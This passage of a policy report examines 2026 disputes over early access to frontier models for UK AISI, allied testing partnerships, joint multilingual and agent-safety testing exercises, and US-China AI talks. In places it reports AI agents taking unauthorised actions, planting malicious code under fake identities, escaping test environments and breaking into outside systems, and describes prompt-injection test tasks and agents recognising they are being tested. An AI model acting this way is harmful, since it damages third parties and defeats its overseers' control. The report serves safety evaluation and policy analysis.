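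There is good evidence that Anthropic withheld the model, but much less about why. The reason may be unrelated to the White House. Weeks earlier, UK AISI had reported that AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions during its cyber tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. According to eWeek, Anthropic then paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its controls. It might have wanted to finish that work before letting the institute test a successor, but this would not explain why every other organisation outside the United States also had to wait. Anthropic's remark about coordinating with the government makes official involvement the likelier explanation, though it does not prove that officials told the company to exclude the institute.

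### The request and its reversal

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, used his trip to the United Nations to promote UK AISI as a leader in AI safety, and met Trump in New York on 22 September. Two days later Politico reported the White House's request and traced it to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security.

Politico based its report on a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. None of these sources was named, and the British official may have been Politico's second source. The account is still fairly credible because the American official defended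 the request instead of denying it, and officials of both governments said it had been made, though they had different interests in the story.

On the record, the British government said only that the institute continued to work closely with the American government and with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House did not respond to reporters, and neither company commented on the substance.

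Several later accounts are more definite than this evidence allows. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* calls the request a ban and states that it led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, whereas Politico had written only that Anthropic "appears" to have complied. The reports do not date the request, and Mythos 5.1 came out more than three weeks before anyone reported the request. Kelly connects the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the companies had launched all three on 22 September, before Politico published its story. It is unclear whether UK AISI had tested any of them before launch.

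The British test of GPT-6 Astra is also hard to reconcile with the American official's statement to Politico that reviewing models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model". American testers may have finished with Astra early enough to leave the British some time, or the policy may have been looser in practice than the official implied. Either way, the institute still had access to at least one important American model.

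The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed its decision. Companies could again give the institute early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment on The Telegraph's report either.

The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced in a London speech that Britain had worked with the American government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. "Retain" suggests that Britain had never lost access, but Bloomberg called the outcome a reversal of American policy. The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan also told Bloomberg he was very confident the institute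 would be able to test the latest models.

He named one model that the institute was already evaluating, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This is the firmest evidence of access in October, but it has little bearing on the dispute, because the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Telegraph reported, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), that the institute would get early access to models from all three companies. None of these reports establishes that the institute received Mythos 5.1, and none describes a written agreement or the conditions attached to the reversal.

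### Security or protectionism?

The official explained that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before its partners received the models. This is a serious reason, because a model that can find unknown weaknesses in software is dangerous to anyone who has not yet repaired them, and an early review gives American agencies time to look for weaknesses in their own networks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the June order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

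After recent incidents, a government could reasonably conclude that testing powerful models abroad carries some risk. The day before Politico's report, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June. UK AISI's own tests had also gone wrong. In one, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented fake identities to persuade its maintainer to accept the code. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards. The maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found no real harm.

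But that is mainly an argument for safer test environments, wherever the tests take place. Anthropic has admitted that agents escaped from environments used to test its models and broke into other organisations' systems.

The security argument is also a better reason for American agencies to start early than for British testers to wait. Making the institute wait protects American systems only if it would be dangerous for the institute to have the model. The institute has about 100 employees, some from British intelligence agencies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Several American organisations already had Mythos 5.1. The institute's staff had also found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, so keeping them away from a model probably leaves more flaws in it at launch, including for American users.

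Those who see protectionism can point to the official's other remark, that the White House wanted to go first "because they're American companies". That reason is about ownership and would apply equally to a harmless model. Chatham House, writing about the June limits, also calls American policy protectionist and argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence countries would need in a shared crisis.

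The word fits June better than September. In June foreign businesses lost a product that their American competitors might have kept if Anthropic had not suspended it for everyone. UK AISI sells nothing that competes with American models, and its free testing benefits the companies that make them. "Priority" seems to better describe what Washington wanted in September. The security motive may well have been sincere, even if it was a poor reason to make an ally wait.

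### Why a request was enough

UK AISI still depended on voluntary agreements with AI companies, since neither the 2024 memorandum nor the 2025 one requires companies to hand over models. The June order does not mention foreign testing institutes. UK AISI might count as a "trusted partner", but it would then get access after the American government.

The companies have strong reasons to do what Washington asks, even when it has no legal power to insist. The government buys their products and influences which customers get early access to their models. It had also acted against Anthropic when it was unhappy with the company. Earlier in 2026 the Department of War labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation no American company had received before, and in June the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's foreign users with a single letter. RUSI warns that the government can also order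 companies to provide what they offer voluntarily.

The British government has no comparable hold over the companies. It can offer skilled testers and friendly relations, but a company that disappoints UK AISI loses only some free advice. Disappointing the White House may mean losing contracts or markets. A voluntary agreement between the institute and a company therefore works only as long as the company's own government doesn't object. The European Union's AI Office has the legal power to require access to models, though such a power would not remove the pressure from Washington.

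### How a first review uses up the second tester's time

The following hypothetical example uses Ardia and Belmor, the two countries invented earlier, and a made-up number of days for each stage.

A developer in Ardia finishes a model on 1 March 2027 and plans to release it on 12 April, which leaves 42 days for testing. Belmor's institute needs all 42 days to connect the model to its software and run trials, test the model's capabilities, and attack its safeguards, then wait a week while the developer makes repairs, attack the safeguards again, and report the results.

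If both institutes get the model on 1 March, Belmor has time for all its tests. But if Ardia's government asks for an exclusive 30-day review, the longest period in the real American order, Belmor gets the model on 31 March and has only 12 days to test it.

| Stage | Days needed | If both start on 1 March | If Ardia goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up and trial runs | 7 | 1–7 March | 31 March–6 April |
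| Capability tests | 14 | 8–21 March | 7–11 April, unfinished |
| Attacks on safeguards | 7 | 22–28 March | Dropped |
| Developer's repairs | 7 | 29 March–4 April | Dropped |
| New attacks and report | 7 | 5–11 April | Dropped |

Belmor has lost 71% of its time, and the effect on its work is even greater. It can't safely skip the set-up, given the software faults that the American and British institutes had to correct in 2024, so it has five days left for testing. It could spend them on cyber tests and drop biology, or drop capability tests altogether and attack the safeguards. Even if it chose the safeguards and found a serious flaw on the first day, 7 April, the developer would have less than the full week it needs for repairs, and nobody would have time to check them.

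Extra staff would help only a little. They could run more capability tests at once, but attacking the model, repairing it and attacking it again have to happen in that order. UK AISI and OpenAI repeated this cycle for months in 2025, and it is the part of the work most likely to improve the model.

The developer could give Belmor its full 42 days by postponing the release to 12 May. A company with close competitors would probably hate to lose a month. It might plan for the review from the start, which the law firm Skadden advises developers to consider in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). But a developer that adds 30 days to its timetable for Ardia may not add any for Belmor.

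With a review of only ten days, Belmor would still have 32 days, enough for the repairs and the second attack if it shortened its capability tests. Belmor loses time only because the review is exclusive. Two institutes can test copies of the same model at once, as the American and British institutes did with Claude.

### How dependent was Britain?

If the unnamed officials are right, UK AISI needed Washington's consent in September to test unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which brought it close to subordination. It could still test released models, and the reported request did not cover Google. The dependence was partial, but it affected testing before release, when the institute can do most to change a model.

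The institute lost access to models even though Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government body of its kind and both companies had publicly praised its work the year before. It apparently regained access because a minister lobbied for it. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for getting ministers and technology executives talking. It is good that this worked, but a testing programme is not very secure if its access to models depends on a minister's lobbying and a summit with the King.

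No one has publicly explained the quick reversal, so it is hard to tell whether the institute's usefulness, Narayan's lobbying or something else caused it. The reversal could still be a sign that the institute is too useful for Washington to exclude for long, since helping to find flaws in American models gives it leverage.

The harm done by the interruption is equally hard to judge. UK AISI might have found a serious flaw in Mythos 5.1 before its release, or it might have found nothing that Anthropic and the American testers had missed. One episode is also too little evidence of how often Washington will make such requests. Narayan himself said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

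Access returned within weeks, but that is less reassuring for testing than it would be in most disputes between allies. An institute that loses access for three weeks may miss its whole chance to test a model before release, while a company that loses an export licence for that long can usually still make the sale afterwards.

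## What have other partnerships between allies added?

On 13 October 2026, the day after Narayan announced that Britain had kept its access to American models, Britain and Canada renewed their own partnership on AI security. The British government had been interested in other partners since at least April, when Liz Kendall, as technology secretary, said that Britain would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She said that many countries wanted to learn from UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos, and that none of this should weaken the relationship with the United States.

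Canada can offer Britain skilled staff, other languages and a second set of results to compare with Britain's own, though not early access to American models. But agreements between pairs of allies have mostly produced promises, and allies other than the United States and Britain have done most of their published testing together in a larger network of institutes. South Korea and Singapore are the clearest exception.

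### Britain and Canada

Claims Journal (2024) reported that Britain and the United States were already working on similar partnerships with other countries when they signed their memorandum in April 2024. Britain and Canada announced a partnership on 20 May. Canada had not yet given details of its AI safety institute, so the two governments left much of the agreement to be worked out later.

Britain and Canada made some fairly concrete promises, set out in the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024). UK AISI would share its priority access to the AI Research Resource, Britain's public computing facilities for AI research, with the Canadian institute for joint work. The governments would arrange secondments and work towards a full memorandum on AI safety. The institutes also intended to work with their American counterpart on "systemic AI safety", which means protecting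 the parts of society in which people use AI.

The 2026 renewal of the UK-Canada partnership has different priorities. The two governments published the same text under separate titles, the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026).

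| Subject | May 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Will create "pathways" for sharing expertise | Will establish regular exchanges |
| Tests of models | No promise | "Exploring" coordinated evaluations |
| Staff | Will put measures in place for secondments | "Exploring" staff exchanges |
| Computing power | UK AISI will share its priority access | No mention |
| Standards | Will regularly exchange information | Will collaborate on standards that work in both countries |
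| Sensitive information | No mention | Will improve sharing, partly through Five Eyes channels |
| Further agreement | Will work towards a memorandum | No mention |

Only the coordinated evaluations would count as testing under the yardstick, and the governments have committed only to exploring them. If they go ahead, "coordinated" probably means parallel testing. Britain's 2024 memorandum with the United States at least specified one joint test on a public model. The renewal sets no number of tests and no deadline, so nobody could say in a year's time that the two governments had failed to do what they promised.

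The regular exchanges are a firmer promise, though the text leaves open whether the institutes will hand over test methods or only exchange views.

The 2026 wording on staff is weaker than the 2024 wording, which is odd for a renewal that the governments present as a "strengthened focus". The secondments may have taken place and the two sides may now be considering more, or they may never have happened. The renewal doesn't explain the change, or what became of the shared computing power and the planned memorandum.

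The governments hope that common standards will "enable recognition" of good security practices, which falls short of mutual recognition of test results. Common standards might eventually make such an arrangement easier, but neither side has promised to give up any of its own tests.

Neither government named a test that the two institutes had run as a pair since 2024. The joint action they mentioned was a call in June 2026 for organisations to act on cyber risks from AI, made through Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Governments that renew a partnership usually list its achievements, so the omission suggests there was no such test, or none they wanted to publicise. It isn't proof, because institutes sometimes keep results to themselves, as UK AISI did with its biology findings.

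### Other pairs

Australia signed similar agreements with both countries in 2026. The table includes them, along with two Asian pairs that published test results.

| Pair | Date | Promise on testing | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia and Canada | March 2026 | Cooperation "may include" joint projects on test methods | None named in the agreement |
| Australia and the UK | May 2026 | "Aim to" share best practices and do joint research on testing | None named in the official overview |
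| Japan and Singapore | February 2025 | – | A report on testing in several languages, produced within the network |
| South Korea and Singapore | January and June 2026 | – | Two reports on AI agents |

Of Australia's two agreements, the one with Canada has the fuller public text. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) gave the two sides 30 days to name the officials in charge and 180 days to write a workplan. If the memorandum took effect on 5 March, the date of its publication, the workplan was due on 1 September. The UK-Canada renewal has no such deadlines, but these apply only to paperwork. The memorandum provides no money and is not legally binding.

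The memorandum also doesn't authorise the two countries to share classified or sensitive information, and anything they do exchange is confidential unless they agree otherwise. Each side should coordinate with the other, "as appropriate", before telling the public about their joint work. Such caution is normal between governments, but it could delay the publication of an awkward result. The memorandum has no provision for cases where one institute wants to publish a finding and the other doesn't.

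Australia and Britain made even looser commitments. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists sharing expertise, doing joint research and supporting the wider network. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds that the agreement will "open the door" to staff exchanges.

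One reason for the vagueness may be that Australia was still setting up its institute when it signed both memoranda, as Canada had been in 2024. It is hard to schedule tests with an institute that has no staff yet. But Australian government researchers had already run tests with foreign institutes through the network in 2025, without an institute or either memorandum.

Japan and Singapore also produced their joint testing report under the network. Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore and Japan released joint testing report for large language model safety* (2025) notes this, but lists the report as a separate announcement by the two countries. Counting it as an extra bilateral test would count the same exercise twice.

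### The network's joint exercises

The network grew out of the AI summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024, a day after the UK-Canada announcement, leaders of ten countries and the European Union endorsed cooperation between institutes, as set out in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In late 2025 the network changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

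Its members have published three joint exercises. The models and languages in the table leave out the separate cyber tests of 2025.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Trial run of testing together | Safeguards in different languages; cyber | AI agents: leaks, fraud and cyber |
| Leaders | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages); UK (cyber) | Singapore (leaks and fraud); UK (cyber) |
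| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | One large closed model and one smaller open model, both unnamed |
| Languages | 14 in one benchmark | 10 | 9 |
| American role | Joint leader | Comments on the cyber analysis | None |

In the 2024 pilot, described earlier, the American institute ran the benchmark in 14 languages. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The network then focused its next exercise mainly on languages.

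#### Testing safeguards in ten languages

For the February 2025 exercise, the institutes translated most of a set of 699 English prompts into nine other languages, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore's institute ran all of them on both models. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable. Staff at the participating institutes, most of them reading their own languages, checked its judgements.

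Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* that safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against jailbreaks. In some languages, including Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili, a model would begin with a warning and then give part of the harmful instructions. Such answers are hard to score, which is one reason the institutes concluded that AI judges still needed human supervision.

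The judge needed more supervision in some languages than in others. Adan and colleagues note that it disagreed with the human reviewers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, so the problem was not confined to languages with little training data.

Translation caused some of the difficulties. An English name left in a Japanese prompt mixes the two languages, and the model may respond to the mixture instead of the request. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture, though this makes it harder to say that the test was the same in two languages. Most results also came from a single run. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on their own systems to see whether a different technical environment would change the answers.

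The institutes were more interested in learning how to run such a test than in the results, and they seem to have learned a good deal. They tested models that anyone could download and published the findings without saying which model had done better.

#### Testing agents

The July 2025 exercise moved on to agents, AI models that use tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 158 tasks for the part on leaks and fraud, half on each. Most came from public collections. Some of those were written for chatbots, so staff had to rewrite questions about how to do something harmful as instructions to do it.

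The tasks were of three kinds. In some, the user asked for something harmful, and the agent passed if it refused. In others, the request was harmless but a file or web page contained a hidden malicious instruction, and the agent failed if it either followed that instruction or refused the whole request. The remaining tasks were harmless but ambiguous or risky, such as sending information to one of two people with the same name. In that example, the agent could pass by asking which person the user meant.

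Translating these tasks was fairly easy, but the tools were harder because they are computer code, and programmers in many countries write parts of their code in English. The institutes decided to follow local habits as far as they could.

The testers used two AI judges this time, and both did worse than the one in the earlier exercise. Adan and colleagues report that the judges disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of verdicts, depending on the judge, and that for most types of risk the disagreement was greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. If a judge is wrong about a third of the time in one language and a sixth of the time in another, a difference between the languages' safety scores may reflect the judge's errors more than the agent's behavior.

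#### The American withdrawal

The United States went from joint leader to non-participant in eight months. Even its part in the February 2025 exercise is uncertain. Adan and colleagues found only a mention of American comments on the cyber analysis, and they rate the evidence for US participation as low. Vij and colleagues' report on the multilingual tests does not list the United States as a participant. None of these accounts gives a reason for its absence.

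The other members seem to have carried on without much difficulty. They had Singapore's and Britain's testing software, and they did not need any company's permission for the multilingual tests because both models were open. But the models were already in public use, so the tests came too late to influence their release.

### Who controlled the tests?

A partner can take part in a joint exercise without being able to run one. Adan and colleagues examine this difference with a framework they call PAAI, which stands for power, access, adequacy and independence.

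They divide power into design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority includes setting the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score an answer, and the lesser power to contribute tasks or languages under someone else's rules. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, money and access to models that a test needs.

The other three parts of the framework cover the evaluator's situation. One is the terms on which it can use the infrastructure, and for how long. Another is whether the test is good enough technically and suits the place where people will use the model. The third is whether the evaluator can choose what to test, publish the results and continue next year without anyone's approval.

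Combining the two kinds of power gives four situations.

| | Controls infrastructure | Doesn't control infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Controls design | Constrained independence | Dependent innovation |
| Doesn't control design | Execution without design | Extractive collaboration |

The independence in the first box is "constrained" because an evaluator may control everything and still run out of money.

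The researchers first applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects. Teams that controlled the design but relied on others for infrastructure achieved at most partial independence. Only two projects were rated "high", a Ugandan study of speech recognition and a South African collection of tweets, and in both the team controlled design and infrastructure. The researchers concede that this result is partly built into their definitions, since they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence.

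Africa's lack of money might explain the pattern, so the paper also examines the network, where most members are rich. It has one record for each institute in each exercise, making 29 rather than 30 because the United States missed the last exercise. Each record shows what the institute designed, whether it ran models, whether it had direct access to them or worked from another institute's results, and what credit it received. The paper records credit separately because being named on a report doesn't show that an institute could repeat the work. The table leaves out exercises in which an institute has no recorded role.

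| Institutes | Ran models | Led or designed new parts | Led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the United Kingdom | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Australia | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | None |
| Japan and the United States | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| France | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | None |
| South Korea | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | None |
| European Union | 1 of 2 | None | None |
| Kenya | None | 1 of 2 | None |
| Canada | None | None | None |

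Institutes that led an exercise also ran the models in it. Canada and Kenya have no recorded model runs. Kenya's part in the design grew from checking answers in Kiswahili to writing ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and the tools for them. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Canada mainly translated, checked answers and analysed results. Since Canada is a rich country, national income alone can't explain who ran models.

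The table rests on only 22 of the 29 records, because the report on the 2024 pilot names only its three leaders, leaving seven records blank. The authors worked from published reports, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's, and they stress that a role may have existed even if it wasn't recorded. They also can't tell whether Canada and Kenya wanted to run models.

The network had a reasonable case for dividing the work as it did. If ten institutes had all run the same prompts on the same models, much of the effort would have been wasted. Singapore could run a test in Kiswahili, but it needed Kenyans to judge the answers. But these exercises were meant to teach institutes how to test. A large part of that skill is setting up the software, finding out why it fails and deciding when to trust a result, and an institute that receives finished results gets little practice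 at any of these.

This matters for the UK-Canada partnership because the two governments describe it in similar terms, as combining Canada's research strengths with Britain's expertise in testing. If they divide coordinated evaluations that way, British staff could easily end up running the models while Canadian staff analyse the output, as in the network's cyber tests. The partnership would add more if Canadian staff also ran some of the tests.

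### The test that South Korea and Singapore ran

Adan and colleagues found no further exercise published by the network as of October 2026, but two of its members had continued the work on agents by themselves. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) traces the project to a problem in the July 2025 exercise, where agents had mishandled sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. The fake data was also too obvious. Agents given an address like bob@example.com tended to assume they were in a test, so their behaviour was a poor guide to what they would do in a real office.

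South Korea and Singapore set out to build more realistic tasks. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe twelve scenarios, six from each country's institute. In one of Singapore's, an agent has to arrange a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes from that meeting also contain a reminder to consider suing the other company, and the agent should send this reminder only to its own side. In one of South Korea's, the agent passes a customer's details to two business partners, and each partner is allowed to see only some of them.

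A second AI model played the user and answered the agent's questions. The same model, with different instructions, then checked the record of each run against five to fifteen yes-or-no criteria. Some criteria measured whether the agent had done the job, and others whether it had protected the data. If the agent never reached a step where it could leak data, such as sending an email, the institutes left the criteria for that step out of the safety score instead of counting them as passed.

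Each institute ran all twelve scenarios ten times on each of three models, for 720 runs in total. They agreed on the scenarios, models, judge and criteria, but each built its own testing software, partly to see whether using different software would affect the results. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent did everything correctly and safely.

| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's runs | South Korea's runs |
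|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore's | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore's | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| South Korea's | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| South Korea's | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| South Korea's | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Baek and colleagues stress how hard it was to reproduce results with separate software, but on this measure five of the six pairs of scores are within five percentage points of each other. The exception is Model B on Singapore's scenarios, where the scores differ by 23 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because with 60 runs on each side the standard error of the difference is at most about nine points. Model B was almost always safe in both sets of runs, but it completed the job correctly much less often in South Korea's.

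The two institutes' results also differed in ways the combined score doesn't show. On the Korean scenarios, Model B met the largest share of the correctness criteria in Singapore's runs, but Model A did in South Korea's. A company choosing an agent for office work might have picked a different one depending on which institute's results it read.

Several differences in the software could have contributed. South Korea gave the agent a tool for asking the user questions, whereas Singapore's software passed messages between the agent and the user. Singapore limited each run to 60 steps and South Korea to 150 messages, which are different units. Singapore's software cut off 17 runs, all on the Korean scenarios, and the institute left them out of its scores, while South Korea had no such runs to exclude.

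An earlier round, which the Singapore AI Safety Institute reported in January, had produced larger gaps between the two institutes' results. The best model was fully correct and safe in 39% of Singapore's runs and only 8% of South Korea's. The institutes then refined the test, but they also changed the models, so the refinements may not fully explain the closer results in June. In the earlier round, staff checked a tenth of the runs by hand, and at both institutes they disagreed with the AI judge on 18% of safety verdicts.

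This was joint testing in the strict sense, because the two institutes designed the test together and both ran all of it. It also meets one part of the yardstick better than most of the American and British work. Either institute could have written scenarios and tested agents alone, but it could not have known that its own software could move a score by more than 20 points. The institutes didn't name the models, so it is impossible to tell whether the findings improved any product.

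Pairs of allies have run tests that the network did not, but no named test has yet come from the agreements that Britain, Canada and Australia signed with one another. The American and British institutes needed the companies' cooperation because they tested unreleased models. South Korea and Singapore needed much less, because the three models they tested were all available through ordinary online interfaces. They did not have to wait for early copies, but they could still have lost access to two of the models, which were closed. A company can cut off foreign users of a closed model, as Anthropic had to in June 2026.

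## What have the US-China talks on AI produced since 2024?

The United States and China have not tested an AI model together, and neither government has announced sharing a testing method with the other. Their talks have led to an agreement to keep talking, a promise to warn each other of AI incidents, and statements by their presidents that humans should control certain military decisions. South Korea and Singapore achieved far more on testing in half a year, but their institutes had set out to run a test, while the first American and Chinese delegations met only to discuss their concerns.

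The table lists the main official meetings and where each falls on the five-step yardstick.

| Date | Meeting | Result | Form of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | Officials, Geneva | Two separate statements | Exchange of views |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Outside the yardstick |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Trump and Xi, Beijing | Agreement to launch a dialogue | None yet |
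| 20 September 2026 | Trade delegations, New York | American proposal for incident alerts | Exchange of views |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi, Washington | Agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel | Promise to exchange views |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | Unwritten understanding on military AI, according to Washington | Outside the yardstick |

### Geneva, May 2024

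The Geneva talks grew out of Biden and Xi's November 2023 summit in Woodside, near San Francisco, where both leaders said the risks of advanced AI needed attention. Before the talks, the White House announced that the two sides would discuss how they understood those risks and what they were doing about them. It did not mention testing or any decisions the delegations might make.

Two officials led the American team: Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology and national security at the White House, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Commerce Department also sent representatives. *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024) lists six bodies on the Chinese side: the foreign affairs, science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator, and the office of the Communist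 Party's foreign affairs commission.

The two governments published separate accounts afterwards. Watson called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the United States had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", but she gave no examples. Beijing said its representatives had rebuked Washington over "restrictions and pressure", according to Keaten and Chan's Associated Press report, *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*. Beijing was probably referring mainly to American limits on selling advanced chips to China.

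The Americans complained about China's use of AI and the Chinese about US export controls, so the delegations could discuss either complaint at length without addressing the other. The Carnegie Endowment explains the lack of progress in much the same way, saying that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted.

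The list of agencies fits Carnegie's account only loosely. China's science and industry ministries both attended and presumably had people who could follow a technical discussion. The US Commerce Department housed US AISI but also administered the export controls, so its presence doesn't show which conversation Washington had prepared for. But it is unclear from Watson or the list who did the talking, and Carnegie's account would explain why each side came away with a different grievance.

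By that standard, the Geneva talks were only an exchange of views. Six weeks earlier, the same Commerce Department had signed the memorandum with Britain, promising a joint test on a public model. The United States therefore had an institute ready to plan tests with other countries, but it did not publicly offer China anything similar.

### Why no second round followed

No further official round took place for 28 months. Neither government seems to have given a public reason, so any explanation is partly guesswork.

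The mismatch in Geneva is one likely cause. If China mainly wanted relief from export controls and the United States refused to discuss it, another meeting offered Beijing little. Carnegie writes that in 2024 Washington rejected a "chips for safety" deal, which would have eased the controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments, and argues that it should reject such a deal again. There are good reasons for that view, because safety commitments are much harder to verify than chips are to count, and the United States could easily ease the controls in return for commitments it couldn't check. But without such a deal, the United States had to find another reason for China to attend.

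The timing of the American election also made a second round less likely. The vote came less than six months after the Geneva talks, and in January 2025 a new administration replaced the one that had organised them.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear weapons, which showed that the two governments still had some interest in discussing AI. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, an article on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, treats this agreement as the forerunner of the understanding that Trump and Xi reached two years later.

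The nuclear statement is the most definite agreement on AI that the two countries reached in the Biden years. The Geneva meeting may have helped by getting officials used to the topic, but the commitment came from the two presidents. It was also different in kind from anything a technical dialogue would produce, because neither side had to learn how an AI model behaves, reveal anything about its own models or change what its companies were doing. Each leader only had to say that he would not let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons, which he almost certainly had no wish to do anyway.

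Both governments therefore gave up little by making the statement, but it does give their officials something to cite if a general or a contractor proposes automating a launch. It covers only the final decision, which a human could make while depending entirely on an AI system for the warning that missiles are on their way. Neither government can check that the other is keeping its word. The statement involves no evaluation, so the yardstick doesn't apply to it.

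### What experts did without their governments

Scientists and former officials from the two countries also meet unofficially, in what diplomats call Track II dialogues. Participants can speak more freely than current officials because they cannot commit their governments to anything.

The best-known series of talks on AI safety is the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At its March 2024 meeting in Beijing, two months before the Geneva talks, leading Chinese and Western researchers signed a statement on "red lines" that no AI system should cross. The red lines included self-copying or self-improvement without explicit human approval, help with weapons of mass destruction, and autonomous cyberattacks. The series continued in Venice in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025, while the official dialogue was dormant.

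The red lines were closer to testing than anything the governments published in those years. A tester can turn "no system should copy itself" into a task by giving a model a computer, some credentials and a reason to make copies, then seeing what it does. But a test also has to specify what counts as copying, how many attempts the model gets and what score should cause alarm. The statement leaves out these details, on which the American and British institutes spent most of their effort. The signatories also had no power to make a company change a model.

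It is hard to establish whether any of this reached the official talks. The 2026 agreements contain no red lines, and their references to human control are too general to trace to anyone. Organisers of such exchanges tend to make a more modest claim for them. Tsinghua University's *China-U.S. Cooperation After Resuming Intergovernmental Dialogue on AI* (2026), which introduces a discussion of what Track II can do when trust is low, suggests that keeping channels open "may itself become an important form of risk mitigation". This claim is plausible but hard to disprove.

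### The restart of 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The following Tuesday, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two presidents had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. The White House had not yet formally announced the dialogue, although Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confirmed it informally, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

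A commentary from China's Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising" and credited the summit with giving the subject a more pragmatic framework. But the two governments had agreed only to hold a dialogue, and had not yet said who would take part or what it would cover.

The two governments took most of the summer to decide who would attend. In July Reuters, citing five unnamed sources, reported that Bessent would lead the American side and that the talks would probably take place in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. Quartz (2026), which carried the report, adds that China planned to spend the next month deciding which ministries to send. It was reasonable to take time over this, since the choice of delegates may have caused much of the trouble at the Geneva talks.

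The delegations met on the evening of Sunday 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team, and Jamieson Greer, a senior American trade official, took part alongside Bessent. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that "threaten national security", according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing Deutsche Welle.

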